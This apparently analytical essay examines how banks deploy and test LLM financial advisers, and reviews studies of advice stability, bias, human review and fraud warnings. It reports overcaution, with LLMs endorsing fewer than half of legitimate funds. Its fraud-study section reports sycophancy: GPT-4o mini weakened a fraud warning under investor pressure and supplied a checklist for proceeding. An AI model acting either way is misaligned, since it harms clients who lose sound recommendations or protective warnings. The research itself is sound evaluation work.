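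JPMorgan's private bank built Ask D.A.V.I.D., which answers questions about the thousands of investment products the bank follows. If a client asks in a meeting why the bank dropped a fund, the adviser can ask the system and get a short answer with a link to the research. The private bank also uses AI to take on new clients and to give advisers faster access to its investment views, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan's private bank using AI to make advisers more efficient* (2026). The adviser still makes the recommendation in all of these uses.

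A separate JPMorgan project does choose investments, but only in tests. Eight agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models classified the state of the markets and shifted money between asset classes accordingly. In a backtest over roughly 20 years, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, with smaller fluctuations. A language model may have an unfair advantage in such a test because its training data describes the crashes and recoveries of that period. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* reports that JPMorgan warned about the limits of backtests and said the agents should complement human expertise.

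Wells Fargo is the hardest of the four to classify. Williams (2026) reports in *200,000 reasons to thoughtfully integrate AI* that the bank's AI chief, Andre Mansour, is working on systems for both advisers and clients. It is unclear whether any of these systems recommends investments or who would approve the recommendations.

### How Morgan Stanley tested its assistant

Kaitlin Elliott, who leads Morgan Stanley's work on generative AI, has described the bank's testing in unusual detail. Her account appears in *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025), a conversation published on the blog of Scale, a company that helps large firms build AI systems.

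Before 2022, the bank spent several years writing 10,000 standard answers for an older virtual assistant, which could answer only 10% to 20% of employees' questions. Elliott's team then gave an early LLM the bank's procedures and research reports. The team ended up with what engineers now call retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and the LLM writes an answer from them.

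The developers soon found they couldn't judge the answers. When they asked how to open a client account, the model listed steps that looked right to Elliott, but she was not an adviser and would not have noticed if an essential step was missing. The bank therefore had advisers and their support staff ask questions and sort the bad answers into inaccurate, incomplete and made-up ones. They also checked whether each answer came from the right source. Many of the faults came from the search, not the model.

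The team gave the model and a human expert the same 25 questions and an hour each to answer them. The model answered all 25, but the expert did not finish. Elliott considers the model's answers much better. The time limit favoured the model, since it gave the expert less than two and a half minutes per question.

The pilot lasted nine months. The team first tried to grade answers automatically with cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are. The results were uninformative, probably because an answer with one wrong number is almost the same text as the correct one. The team then picked 500 questions and reran them whenever it changed the search or the prompts. It aimed for good answers 80% of the time before release.

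Since the launch, annotators have graded perhaps 100 real answers a day. They check whether each answer is accurate and complete and whether a better article was available. If the true share of good answers is 80%, the share in a sample of 100 can range from about 72% to 88% by chance. Annotators can therefore tell from one day's sample that the search has stopped filtering out old articles, but not that quality has slipped by three points. Pooling 20 days narrows the range to between 78% and 82%. The bank now also uses an LLM to grade thousands of answers.

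An 80% target allows up to one answer in five to be poor, and the adviser has to notice which ones are. Elliott defends the target by pointing out that people manage only about 40% on the same task, and that bank employees can judge a response as they would a search result. But an adviser often asks because she doesn't know the answer, so she may well miss an error unless she opens the source. Neither the 500 questions nor the daily grades measure how often advisers catch errors.

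In September 2025 the bank had not yet tried sending a model's output directly to clients, and Elliott wanted more consistent accuracy for anything that did go to them directly. By July 2026 the bank was planning to test assistants that talk to clients at any hour. Maranca promises human oversight at all times, but advisers can hardly read every reply before it goes out if clients can write at any hour.

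In *Multi-Agent Frontiers*, a talk by two people from JPMorgan's private bank, one speaker says that a general model usually gets less than half of the answers right in a specialised field. Better searching and prompting can raise accuracy to 80%, and separate workflows for different kinds of question can raise it to 90%. A second LLM checks whether each answer makes sense and, if not, has the system try again. Human experts help with the remaining errors.

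Referring answers to an expert only works if the system can identify which answers need one. Sharma's fraud agent never escalated a case, even though it got 21 of 60 wrong. JPMorgan does not report how often Ask D.A.V.I.D. refers an answer to a person, or how often it should have done so.

Both banks tested tools that retrieve facts, such as why the bank dropped a fund, and a grader can look those up. A grader has no reference answer for how much of a client's money belongs in shares, so researchers have tested investment advice from LLMs by comparing the advice given to different clients, or to the same client under slightly different conditions.

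### One answer outweighs the rest of the profile

Suitability depends on how much risk a client is willing to take and how much she can afford to take. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which of the two influences language models' recommendations. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other characteristics varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for each client from a menu of 20 products.

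To find out which facts about a client mattered, Ross and Lo trained a simple model to predict each LLM's allocations from the client's profile, then measured how much each fact contributed to the prediction. They also measured how much different clients' portfolios overlapped, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Contribution of stated risk tolerance to the share in equities | The same, with web search | Average overlap between clients | The same, with web search |
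|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Income counted for very little. Age and the investment timeline had some influence, but much less than stated risk tolerance, except in GPT-5.4, which spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision which should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They measure it with a concentration index:

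concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the contributions of the *k* facts, which add up to 1. The index equals 1 if one fact contributes everything and 1/*k* if all facts contribute equally. For GPT-4o's equity allocations the index is 0.78, and nearly all of that comes from risk tolerance, whose contribution is 0.882 (0.882² is 0.78).

High concentration can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, whether the client had an education goal mattered most, which makes sense because the menu included a college savings plan. A client's willingness to take risk should also matter a great deal. It is more worrying that the models made so little use of the facts that show how much risk she can afford to take. If a client describes herself as an aggressive investor but needs the money in three years, the timeline ought to override her answer.

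The models also explained in writing how the profile had led to the portfolio, and these explanations could mislead an adviser. Two LLMs from other companies compared GPT-5.4's explanations with and without web search. They judged the ones written with web search more specific in 72% of cases and deeper in 83%. But web search made the portfolios of different clients more alike, so an adviser who judged the tool by its explanations would have wrongly thought that the advice had become more personal.

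### The same client, asked twice

Advice that depends mostly on one answer is likely to change when that answer changes. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, and 41% of those who answered both times chose a different one in 2009.

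Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent LLMs the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model received every profile once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts unchanged. As a control, the researchers repeated identical prompts for 200 households. The table shows the average change in the recommended share, in percentage points.

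| Model | All households | Households that changed their answer | Identical prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a client with €80,000, a change of 24 to 35 percentage points would move roughly €19,000 to €28,000 between stocks and safer investments. The models' randomness explains little of this change, as the last column shows. Rewording the prompt also made little difference, even when the new version told the model to act in the client's best interest.

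The financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reasons. But the result was similar in a second dataset, in which 171 people rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice for them moved by 11 to 18 points on average.

Some movement is right, because advice should follow a real change of mind. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as the person's true attitude plus random noise. The best estimate of the attitude is then:

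estimate = expected + λ × (answer − expected), where λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

"Expected" is the answer predicted from the client's age, income and other facts. ρ is the reliability of the answer, which they take from the correlation between the two surveys (0.47). *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the client's facts explain (0.21). This makes λ about 0.33. If the facts suggest a risk level of 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33, so the advice should move only a third of the way from what a level-2 client would get to what a level-3 client would get.

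By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. However, the calculation counts every difference between a person's two answers as noise. If the answers were more reliable than they seem, with ρ at 0.8, λ would rise to 0.75. Six models' advice would then move only 1.3 to 1.5 times too much, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's would move by about the right amount. The calculation also depends on an assumption about how each model would advise a client whose attitude was known for certain, which Bakshi and colleagues estimate by telling the model that the risk answer is very reliable.

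The advice was least stable for younger people, moving by 20 points on average for households under 40 and by 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also limit the share of stocks they recommend to older clients. At the highest risk rating, they recommended 85% in stocks to clients under 40 but 55% to those aged 60 and over. But at the lowest rating, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients, regardless of age or wealth.

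### When the model misunderstands the client

In both of these studies, the model received a written profile. In a conversation, it has to work out the profile itself and can get it wrong. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this with people recruited at a university in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Each participant read a short story about an investor, then played that investor in a chat with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

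The model first asked about the investor's preferences. It correctly identified 70% of them on average, compared with 85% for a human expert who had the same instructions. With two of the three investors, it did nearly as well as the expert. With the third, who liked risk and looked for undervalued companies, it identified only 53%, about as many as guessing would. Some participants confused value stocks with growth stocks or contradicted themselves, and the model then tended to make up preferences.

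The participant next discussed four stocks with the model, one at a time, and ranked them by how much she wanted to invest in each. Takayanagi and colleagues compared her ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. With four stocks, swapping two adjacent stocks in otherwise identical rankings gives 0.8.

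| Information the model had about the investor | Average correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| Profile with more than half of the preferences right | 0.48 |
| Profile with half or fewer right | −0.23 |

A good profile clearly helped. The evidence that a bad profile is worse than none is weaker, because the published averages imply that only about seven of the 29 participants had a bad one. They may also have understood investing the least, and so might have ranked the stocks badly whatever advice they received.

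Each participant used the model adviser with and without a profile, and they rated the two versions similarly. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood their needs at 5.7 with the profile and 5.8 without. The only statistically significant difference was that they thought the version with the profile provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

Takayanagi and colleagues also gave the model different personalities. People were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9), although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). With so few participants, the difference in the rankings may be due to chance, but there is no evidence that people preferred the better adviser.

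The participants were role-playing with no money at stake, and a newer model would probably make up fewer preferences. Still, the experiment supports the suspicion that the client is a weak second check on a recommendation.

An adviser at the bank should be better at noticing a misunderstanding, because she knows what a value stock is and may have heard the client explain what she wanted. But she will only notice it if she compares the profile with what she remembers, because a proposal that follows logically from the wrong profile will look fine. Morgan Stanley's Debrief puts its notes into the client's file automatically, so an adviser who skims them may pass a mistake on to any later tool that reads the file.

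### Following the advice for a lifetime

None of these studies shows whether following an LLM's advice would leave people better or worse off than they are now. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AI Financial Advice*. They had about 1,000 US adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then used these requests to ask GPT-5.2 for advice in every year of 1,000 simulated lives, from age 22 to 89, with realistic changes in income, jobs and markets.

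The advice was good by the broad principles of economic theory. It put an average of about 65% of savings in stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced this share from about age 45. Nearly everyone who followed it had saved more than $10,000 by age 30. By contrast, a third of the people surveyed owned no stocks, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

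The details of the LLM's advice were less good. When simulated people lost their jobs, the LLM advised them to cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income had fallen, even if they had enough savings to cover the gap. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb, whereas people in the economic model spent their savings faster.

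GPT-5.2 also rarely rebalanced portfolios. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If the stocks double and the bonds stay the same, she has 75% in stocks and is taking more risk than she chose. An adviser would normally suggest selling some of the stocks. GPT-5.2 mostly advised on where to put new savings and left existing holdings alone, so the client's risk changed with the market. A more structured prompt, closer to what a bank might write, improved the advice on spending but not the rebalancing.

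The LLM recommended more stocks to men than to women. About two thirds of the gap arose because men and women wrote different requests. To measure the rest, Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a line such as "I am a man". For the same request, the LLM recommended a higher share in diversified stock funds when the added line identified the writer as a man. Adding the writer's race made essentially no difference.

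Neither this study nor the audit by Bakshi and colleagues shows that LLMs advise worse than people do. Human advisers also treat men and women differently and often give similar portfolios to very different clients.

### What an adviser can see in one proposal

Suppose a client could reasonably hold anywhere from 40% to 70% of her portfolio in stocks. She ticks one box on the risk question, and the model proposes 42%. If she had ticked the next box, it would have proposed 66%. Her adviser could approve either proposal. The problem is that changing one answer moves the recommendation by 24 points, and the adviser sees only one of the two proposals.

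The other faults are hidden in the same way. A proposal that ignores a client's income may suit it by chance. A proposal that puts 58% of a woman's portfolio in stocks looks reasonable until one learns that a man making the same request would have got 61%. Advice to put this year's savings into a stock fund can be sound every year while the whole portfolio becomes too risky. Ross and Lo conclude that checking individual outputs cannot detect heuristic collapse, because the collapse shows only across many clients.

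This problem differs from rubber-stamping because a careful adviser with plenty of time could check every fact in the proposal and still approve it. The error-catch rate does not reveal the problem either, because each recommendation may be acceptable on its own. Morgan Stanley's annotators would have the same difficulty if they graded portfolios one at a time.

Advisers learn little from experience about whether a model treats women and men differently, because clients differ in many other ways. Suppose the model recommends 2 percentage points less in stocks for women than for otherwise identical men, and recommended stock shares have a standard deviation of 15 points across clients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in ordinary records, an adviser would have to compare about 880 women with 880 men, far more clients than one adviser has. A bank could instead send the model pairs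 of profiles that are identical except for gender. It would need about 30 pairs for the same chance of detection, if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

Advisers can still reduce the swings in a model's recommendations, even without noticing them, if they form their own view and average it with the model's proposal. According to earlier research that Bakshi and colleagues cite, an LLM's advice responds about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice does. If a client's changed answer moves the model's proposal by 30 points and the adviser's own view by 10, averaging the two changes the advice by 20 points, compared with 30 if the adviser approves the model's proposal as it is.

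The bank has to look for these faults itself, by running the model on pairs of profiles that differ only in the risk answer, the gender or the income, and checking whether the advice changes as much as it should. The main audit by Bakshi and colleagues and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, so a bank could repeat a similar test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. It should also measure how much the advice differs between clients, because a model that recommended 60% in stocks to everybody would pass every test of consistency.

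Unstable advice from a model is harder to fix than to detect. Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt warning that clients' answers about risk are unreliable. The warning made most models' advice steadier, but it also moved all clients towards a moderate-risk portfolio. The models told clients who had refused to take any risk to put an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%, which is worse advice for those who meant what they said.

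Asking the client worked much better. In a test with 200 of the households, the model received an earlier answer and a new one that differed by one level. Without a follow-up question, the new answer moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the model's side of the conversation included a question about the difference and the client replied that she had ticked the wrong box, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When she replied that the change was deliberate, the advice fully reflected it. The audit and this test produced 77,014 replies in total.

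An adviser could ask this question before the model drafts anything, if her screen shows the client's earlier answer. But the clients in the test followed a script, so they always knew whether they had changed their minds. Real clients will sometimes be unsure, and the adviser will then have to find out how they would feel about an actual loss.

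## Two experiments with human advisers: loan investments and fraud warnings

An adviser's name on a model's investment advice may change what the client does, even if the adviser didn't change the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied what bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks do to a model's advice and how customers respond to the result. They used a predictive model, not an LLM. The decision was whether a customer should invest in a stranger's personal loan, not whether to grant the loan.

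### Bankers who saw a risk rating

In 2021 the bank was considering personal loans as a new investment for its customers. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about a million real loans from a peer-to-peer platform, where private investors fund other people's loans. The network estimated the chance of default from seven facts, such as the interest rate, the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. It correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of loans that were not in its training data.

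The model's estimate determined a risk rating, on a seven-step scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and a recommendation. The recommendation was to invest if the expected payoff was higher than the payoff from keeping the money.

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans from a set of 24. Following the judge-advisor design, each banker gave a first rating and recommendation for a loan, saw the model's rating, and then gave a final rating and recommendation. The researchers picked one of her first and one of her final recommendations at random and paid her €10 for each of the two that was correct. A recommendation was correct if she advised investing in a loan that the borrower repaid, or avoiding one that defaulted.

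The bankers' recommendations matched the model's in about 58% of cases before the bankers saw its rating and in 70% afterwards. The average gap between their ratings and the model's also fell, from 1.4 steps to 0.9. Some of this change may reflect second thoughts, since no group of bankers judged the loans twice without seeing the model's rating.

### Why 30% disagreement is not an override rate

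The remaining 30% is not an override rate, because the bankers never saw the model's recommendation. Yang and colleagues withheld it so that the bankers would think about the rating and not just copy a yes or no. HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work, describes the bankers as gatekeepers, but a gatekeeper sees a recommendation and either lets it through or stops it.

A banker could accept the model's risk rating and still reach the opposite recommendation. One of the loans paid 9.99% a year for three years, so €100 would grow to €133 if the borrower repaid. If a defaulted loan returns nothing, as the study assumes, investing is worthwhile only when the chance of default is below 1 − 100/133, or about 25%. The model rated this loan "low" risk, which covers chances of default from 20% to 40%, and recommended investing. Most of that range is above 25%, so a banker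 who knew only the rating had good reason to advise against investing.

The bankers also seem to have used the scale differently from the model. Their most common rating for the same loan, on which the borrower defaulted, was "high", which on the model's scale is a 60% to 80% chance of default. Yet they most often recommended investing. The 30% therefore mixes disagreement about the risk with disagreement about how much risk is worth taking. Bankers would probably have disagreed less often on an ordinary approval screen, which shows the recommendation.

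### Not significantly worse is not the same as equal

The bankers' final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's (p = 0.23). If bankers and model were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in 23% of such experiments. This does not show that they are equally accurate. The p-value and the sample of 27 bankers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +2 points, which is consistent with bankers making the advice clearly worse or slightly better.

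The bankers would therefore fail a non-inferiority test with the two-point margin that Huyut set in his sanctions study. Even if bankers were exactly as accurate as the model, a study would need about 300 of them to show that they were at most two points worse, assuming they varied as much as these 27.

The published averages can also be used to estimate how often the bankers and the model were each right when they disagreed. When two advisers disagree about a yes-or-no recommendation, exactly one is right. If the bankers and the model disagreed on 30 of every 100 recommendations and the bankers got 3 fewer right, the bankers were right in 13 or 14 of those 30 cases and the model in 16 or 17.

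If the model was right about 70% of the time on these loans, the bankers avoided 45% of its errors but got 24% of its correct cases wrong. Disagreeing with the model equally often but at random would have avoided only 30% of its errors and lowered accuracy by 12 points. So the bankers had some sense of where the model was wrong, but apparently not enough to make up for the good recommendations they didn't follow.

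### Three labels for the advice

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches. Yang and colleagues analysed 130, after removing seven who gave the same answers for every loan. Each customer had €100 per loan to invest or keep. She first decided on ten loans alone, then received advice on each loan and decided again. At least one customer in ten would win a lottery and be paid the outcome of one of her decisions.

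The customers received the advice under one of three labels:

- an AI (45 customers);
- a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had the final say (42 customers);
- a bank manager, with no mention of the AI (43 customers).

Customers in the two manager groups received the same advice, which was the answer that the 27 bankers had given most often for each loan after seeing the model's rating. The researchers told these customers that the advice came from one banker. It differed from the AI's recommendation on two of the ten loans. The bankers corrected a mistake on one and introduced a mistake on the other, so their advice and the AI's were each right on seven loans.

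The risk ratings differed more often, and only four loans had the same rating and recommendation under every label. The table shows how often customers' decisions on these four loans matched the advice.

| | Advice from an AI | Advice from a manager who used an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before seeing the advice | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| Final decision | 68.3% | 79.2% |

The AI's advice barely changed agreement, while the same advice from a manager raised it by about 14 points. After adjusting for customers' age, attitude to risk and first decisions, Yang and colleagues estimated the manager's effect at 15.5 points.

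When the AI was hidden and customers heard only about a manager, they followed the advice 5.4 points more often than customers who also knew about the AI. The difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance, but here too the real difference could be as large as about 13 points.

However, the labels differed in more than the adviser they named. Both labels that mentioned a manager included a promise that her commission was designed to keep the advice in the customer's financial interest. The label that mentioned both the manager and AI also included a statement that the manager could use her expertise to make the assessment more accurate. Some customers may have responded to these statements rather than to the manager.

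A more serious limitation is that the advice was right on all four loans for which it was identical. The estimate of 15.5 points also depends on these loans, because Yang and colleagues' regression gives every combination of loan and advice its own baseline. On the other six loans, it therefore cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the different advice. The experiment shows that a manager's name made customers follow good advice more often. It does not show whether the name would have had the same effect with bad advice, although customers had no obvious way to tell good advice from bad.

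### What a 44.92% higher payoff means

Yang and colleagues report that customers' final payoffs were 44.92% higher when the advice came from a manager with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. This does not mean 44.92% more euros. The researchers took the logarithm of each payoff plus one, found a difference of 0.371 between the groups, and converted it into a percentage:

*e*^0.371 − 1 = 44.92%

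On this scale, a customer who loses her whole €100 scores 0 and one who keeps it scores about 4.6. The result therefore depends mostly on how often people lost everything. It also depends on the unit of currency. If the researchers had counted in cents, the same decisions would have produced an increase of more than 100%.

The difference came from the riskier loans, where it was 0.791 on the logarithmic scale, and there was practically none on the safer loans. The estimate for the riskier loans is based on two loans that later defaulted and that both the AI and the bankers had advised against. Dividing 0.791 by 4.6 gives 0.17, so about 17 more customers in 100 kept their money when a manager's name was on the advice. That is worth about €17 per customer on each of these two loans, a real but much less dramatic benefit.

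Over all ten loans, the advice did not raise the average payoff in euros. If every decision had counted, the customers in all three groups together would have received an average of €115.15 per loan for their first decisions and €110.82 for their final ones. The study's payoff rule also makes it possible to calculate what a perfectly obedient customer would have earned:

| Strategy | Average payoff per €100 |
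|---|---|
| Follow the AI on every loan | €107.46 |
| Follow the bankers on every loan | €111.18 |
| Invest in every loan | €111.58 |
| Never invest | €100.00 |

Investing in everything did so well mainly because of a single loan that turned €100 into €231, which the AI and the bankers had both advised against. With only ten loans, one such case can largely determine the average, so the table is weak evidence of how good the advice would be for a large portfolio. Many savings bank customers may prefer a lower average payoff with fewer total losses, and a logarithmic scale fits that preference better than an average in euros. But the claim that the manager's involvement made customers better off depends on that preference and on very few loans.

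### Why customers followed the manager

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in a 2024 online experiment, with 87 German-speaking participants in the final analysis. They used the same ten loans but removed most of the differences between the labels. Everyone received the bankers' advice, the descriptions were about equally long, and the researchers told both groups that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The only important difference left was whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or from a bank adviser who had used one.

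Participants followed the adviser in 71% of decisions and the AI in 65%. With adjustments similar to those in the field experiment, the difference was 7.1 percentage points, about half the difference in the branches. This smaller figure may be closer to the effect of a human name without the promises about commission, though online participants could also differ from people who visit a branch and receive advice in their own bank's name.

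Before they learned the true accuracy, participants guessed how often each kind of adviser would be right. On average, they expected a banker with an AI to be right 76% of the time, an AI alone 69% and a banker alone 65%. But these guesses did not predict how much they followed the advice, and the type of adviser had about the same effect whether or not the researchers took the guesses into account.

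Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content someone feels about relying on the adviser, explained more. The human adviser raised emotional trust among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, and people with more of it followed the advice more often. Yang and colleagues attribute about 4 points of extra agreement to this in the unsure group, and find no such effect among confident participants.

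This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers tested five explanations, including shared responsibility and confidence in the adviser's competence, and only this one gave a significant result. Participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so following the advice may have made them more comfortable with the adviser, rather than the reverse. Shared responsibility seems an unlikely explanation, because only 17% of participants thought the adviser shared responsibility for their decision.

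### A trusted name on bad advice

If people follow a banker because she makes them feel comfortable, they will probably also follow her when she is wrong. Suppose that her name makes customers switch to the advised choice in an additional share *d* of decisions, regardless of whether the advice is right. If the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

change in the share of correct decisions = *d* × *a* − *d* × (1 − *a*) = *d*(2*a* − 1)

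With *d* at 15.5% and advice that is right 70% of the time, customers make about 6 more correct decisions in 100. When the advice is right 50% of the time, the additional correct and wrong decisions cancel out, and at 40%, customers make about 3 more wrong decisions in 100. Yang and colleagues also warn that misplaced trust in a banker could harm customers if the advice is poor.

This calculation does not depend on whether the banker checked anything. If she approves every recommendation unread, the bank can still truthfully say that she made the final decision, and customers may be just as reassured. A bank could then cut her reviewing time to a few seconds per proposal without any drop in client acceptance. High acceptance is therefore no evidence that the human review works, even though it may be the figure a sales department watches most closely.

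Attaching a human's name to advice can be useful, however, if the advice is good and customers would otherwise ignore it. Scam warnings are an example, because the customer often wants to go ahead with the transaction.

### Warning an investor who is already keen

The savings bank's customers could accept or ignore the advice without arguing. In a conversation about a fraudulent investment, the adviser may face someone who has already made up her mind. LLMs might be especially bad at advising such a person because they tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

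Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested how well LLMs and people maintain a warning when an investor is enthusiastic about an investment. He preregistered the predictions that this enthusiasm would weaken the LLMs' warnings and that LLMs would back down more often than human advisers.

He wrote twelve investment offers. Three were legitimate, such as a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Another three were legal but risky, such as an unregulated lending platform. The remaining six had the features of known frauds and came in three levels of difficulty:

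- impossible returns, such as a cryptocurrency robot that supposedly earns 15% every month, or about 435% a year;
- schemes with a fraudulent structure, such as plots of undeveloped land that will supposedly rise in value once somebody grants planning permission;
- returns that are merely implausible, such as a private fund that has earned 12% every year for nine years, including 2008 and 2020.

For the implausible offers, no single detail proves fraud. The right answer there is a clear warning and no endorsement.

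Each conversation had up to three rounds. The investor opened by either asking for an honest assessment or saying she was already fairly keen. In the second round she pushed back with a statement, for example that she had done her research, that a close friend was happy with a similar investment, or that someone in finance thought it seemed reasonable. In the third she asked a question, such as what it would take for the adviser to support her decision.

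Powdthavee ran 3,360 such conversations with seven LLMs from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In April 2026, 1,201 US adults from an online panel each played the adviser for one offer. They were lay people, but 77.5% answered at least four of five financial literacy questions correctly.

### Who endorsed the frauds

The table shows how often the humans and the LLMs endorsed an offer in their first reply.

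| Offers | Humans | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Legal but risky | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent or highly suspicious | 13–14% | 0% |

The investor's enthusiasm had almost no effect on people's first replies. They endorsed 13.3% of the fraudulent offers when she asked neutrally and 14.1% when she was keen. They had trouble recognising the fraud in both cases. The LLMs' warnings were slightly stronger when she was keen, averaging 4.64 on a five-point scale compared with 4.57 when she was neutral. Powdthavee had predicted the opposite.

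The LLMs rarely warned against the legitimate funds, but they were also cautious about recommending them, endorsing them less than half of the time. An adviser that rarely recommends anything would be of limited use to a bank that wants to propose suitable investments.

The 0% comes from 1,680 conversations, but these covered only six frauds, all modelled on types that regulators have described in public. LLMs were probably trained on many such descriptions, so the result may not hold for a new kind of scam.

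GPT-4o also coded the replies. In a sample of 250 LLM replies on all types of offers, GPT-4o found an endorsement in 3.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found one in 20%. The two models agreed on whether each reply contained a warning, so the finding that LLMs warn against fraud is much firmer than the finding that they never endorse it. Powdthavee had planned to check GPT-4o's coding against 200 replies coded by humans, but did not do so before collecting the data.

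### Two estimates of how often people gave way

A person who warned in the first round could drop the warning in the second, after the investor pushed back. Powdthavee calls this suppression and measured it by asking participants whether their second reply still contained a warning and by using GPT-4o to classify what they had written.

By their own reports, 15.7% to 25.5% of participants dropped the warning, depending on the type of fraud and the opening message. The LLMs dropped it in 0.0% to 7.9% of cases, the opposite of the prediction that they would do so more often than humans. When the investor had been keen from the start, however, 15.7% to 16.9% of participants reported dropping the warning, but the coded text puts the share at only 4.1% to 12.3%.

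The two estimates differ mainly because 28.8% of participants wrote nothing in the second round that GPT-4o could code as advice. Their replies were off-topic or too short, or they declined to give an assessment. Only the self-reported estimate includes these people. When the investor had been keen from the start, 65% of them said they were still warning her, and the other 35% counted as having dropped the warning. That 35% adds about 10 percentage points to the self-reported estimate (28.8% × 35%), so well over half of the self-reported suppression in these conversations seems to come from people who had not written a usable reply.

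Powdthavee treats the self-reports as the main measure, as he had preregistered. He interprets the unusable replies as a loss of interest in the task rather than as giving in to the investor. If he is right, the coded text is the better measure of how people respond to pressure, because someone who types three words to finish a survey has not been persuaded. The reason the warning stopped matters less to the investor. The LLMs still do better on the coded text, with 0.0% to 5.7% in the same conversations, but by a smaller margin.

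The LLMs also differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points out of five in the second round. In one conversation about the fund with nine good years, it dropped its warning and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger under pressure. But Gemini gave much weaker warnings than the other models about the legal but risky offers, so a test that measured only resistance to pressure would have missed its main weakness.

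A bank's own instructions can weaken the warnings too. In a follow-up with four of the models, Powdthavee told them to be encouraging and match the user's enthusiasm. Every first reply to a fraudulent offer still contained a warning, but the warning's strength fell by 0.44 points when the investor was keen. A bank that tunes its assistant for customer satisfaction would therefore need to repeat its fraud tests with the final instructions.

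### How far the results apply to a working bank

The advisers in both experiments had little to lose. A banker who misjudged a loan missed out on €10, and Powdthavee's participants had no stake in the investment. An adviser who endorses a real fraud may face a complaint or lose her job, which should make her more careful. But she may also lose a client by refusing, a pressure neither experiment included. The savings bank's customers invested money the researchers had given them. They might follow a banker less readily with their own savings, or more readily if the larger sum made them anxious.

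The participants' training limits the comparison differently in each study. The 27 bankers were experienced, but personal loans were a new product for their bank. They also advised a "typical customer" rather than a client with particular aims and means, so the study cannot show how well advisers check suitability. Powdthavee's participants had general financial knowledge at best, and it did not protect them much, since 13% to 23% of those who scored high on it still reported dropping their warnings. Fraud investigators might do far better because they learn to expect coached victims and rehearsed stories.

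The bankers gave their 20 ratings and recommendations in about ten minutes, or 30 seconds each. Amalgamated Bank's projection would leave about the same time for a level-1 alert, but the bankers had only seven facts to read and no queue of cases waiting. Powdthavee's participants dealt with one offer each. Neither group reviewed hundreds of similar, mostly harmless cases as alert reviewers do, so the experiments cannot show how attention declines over a shift.

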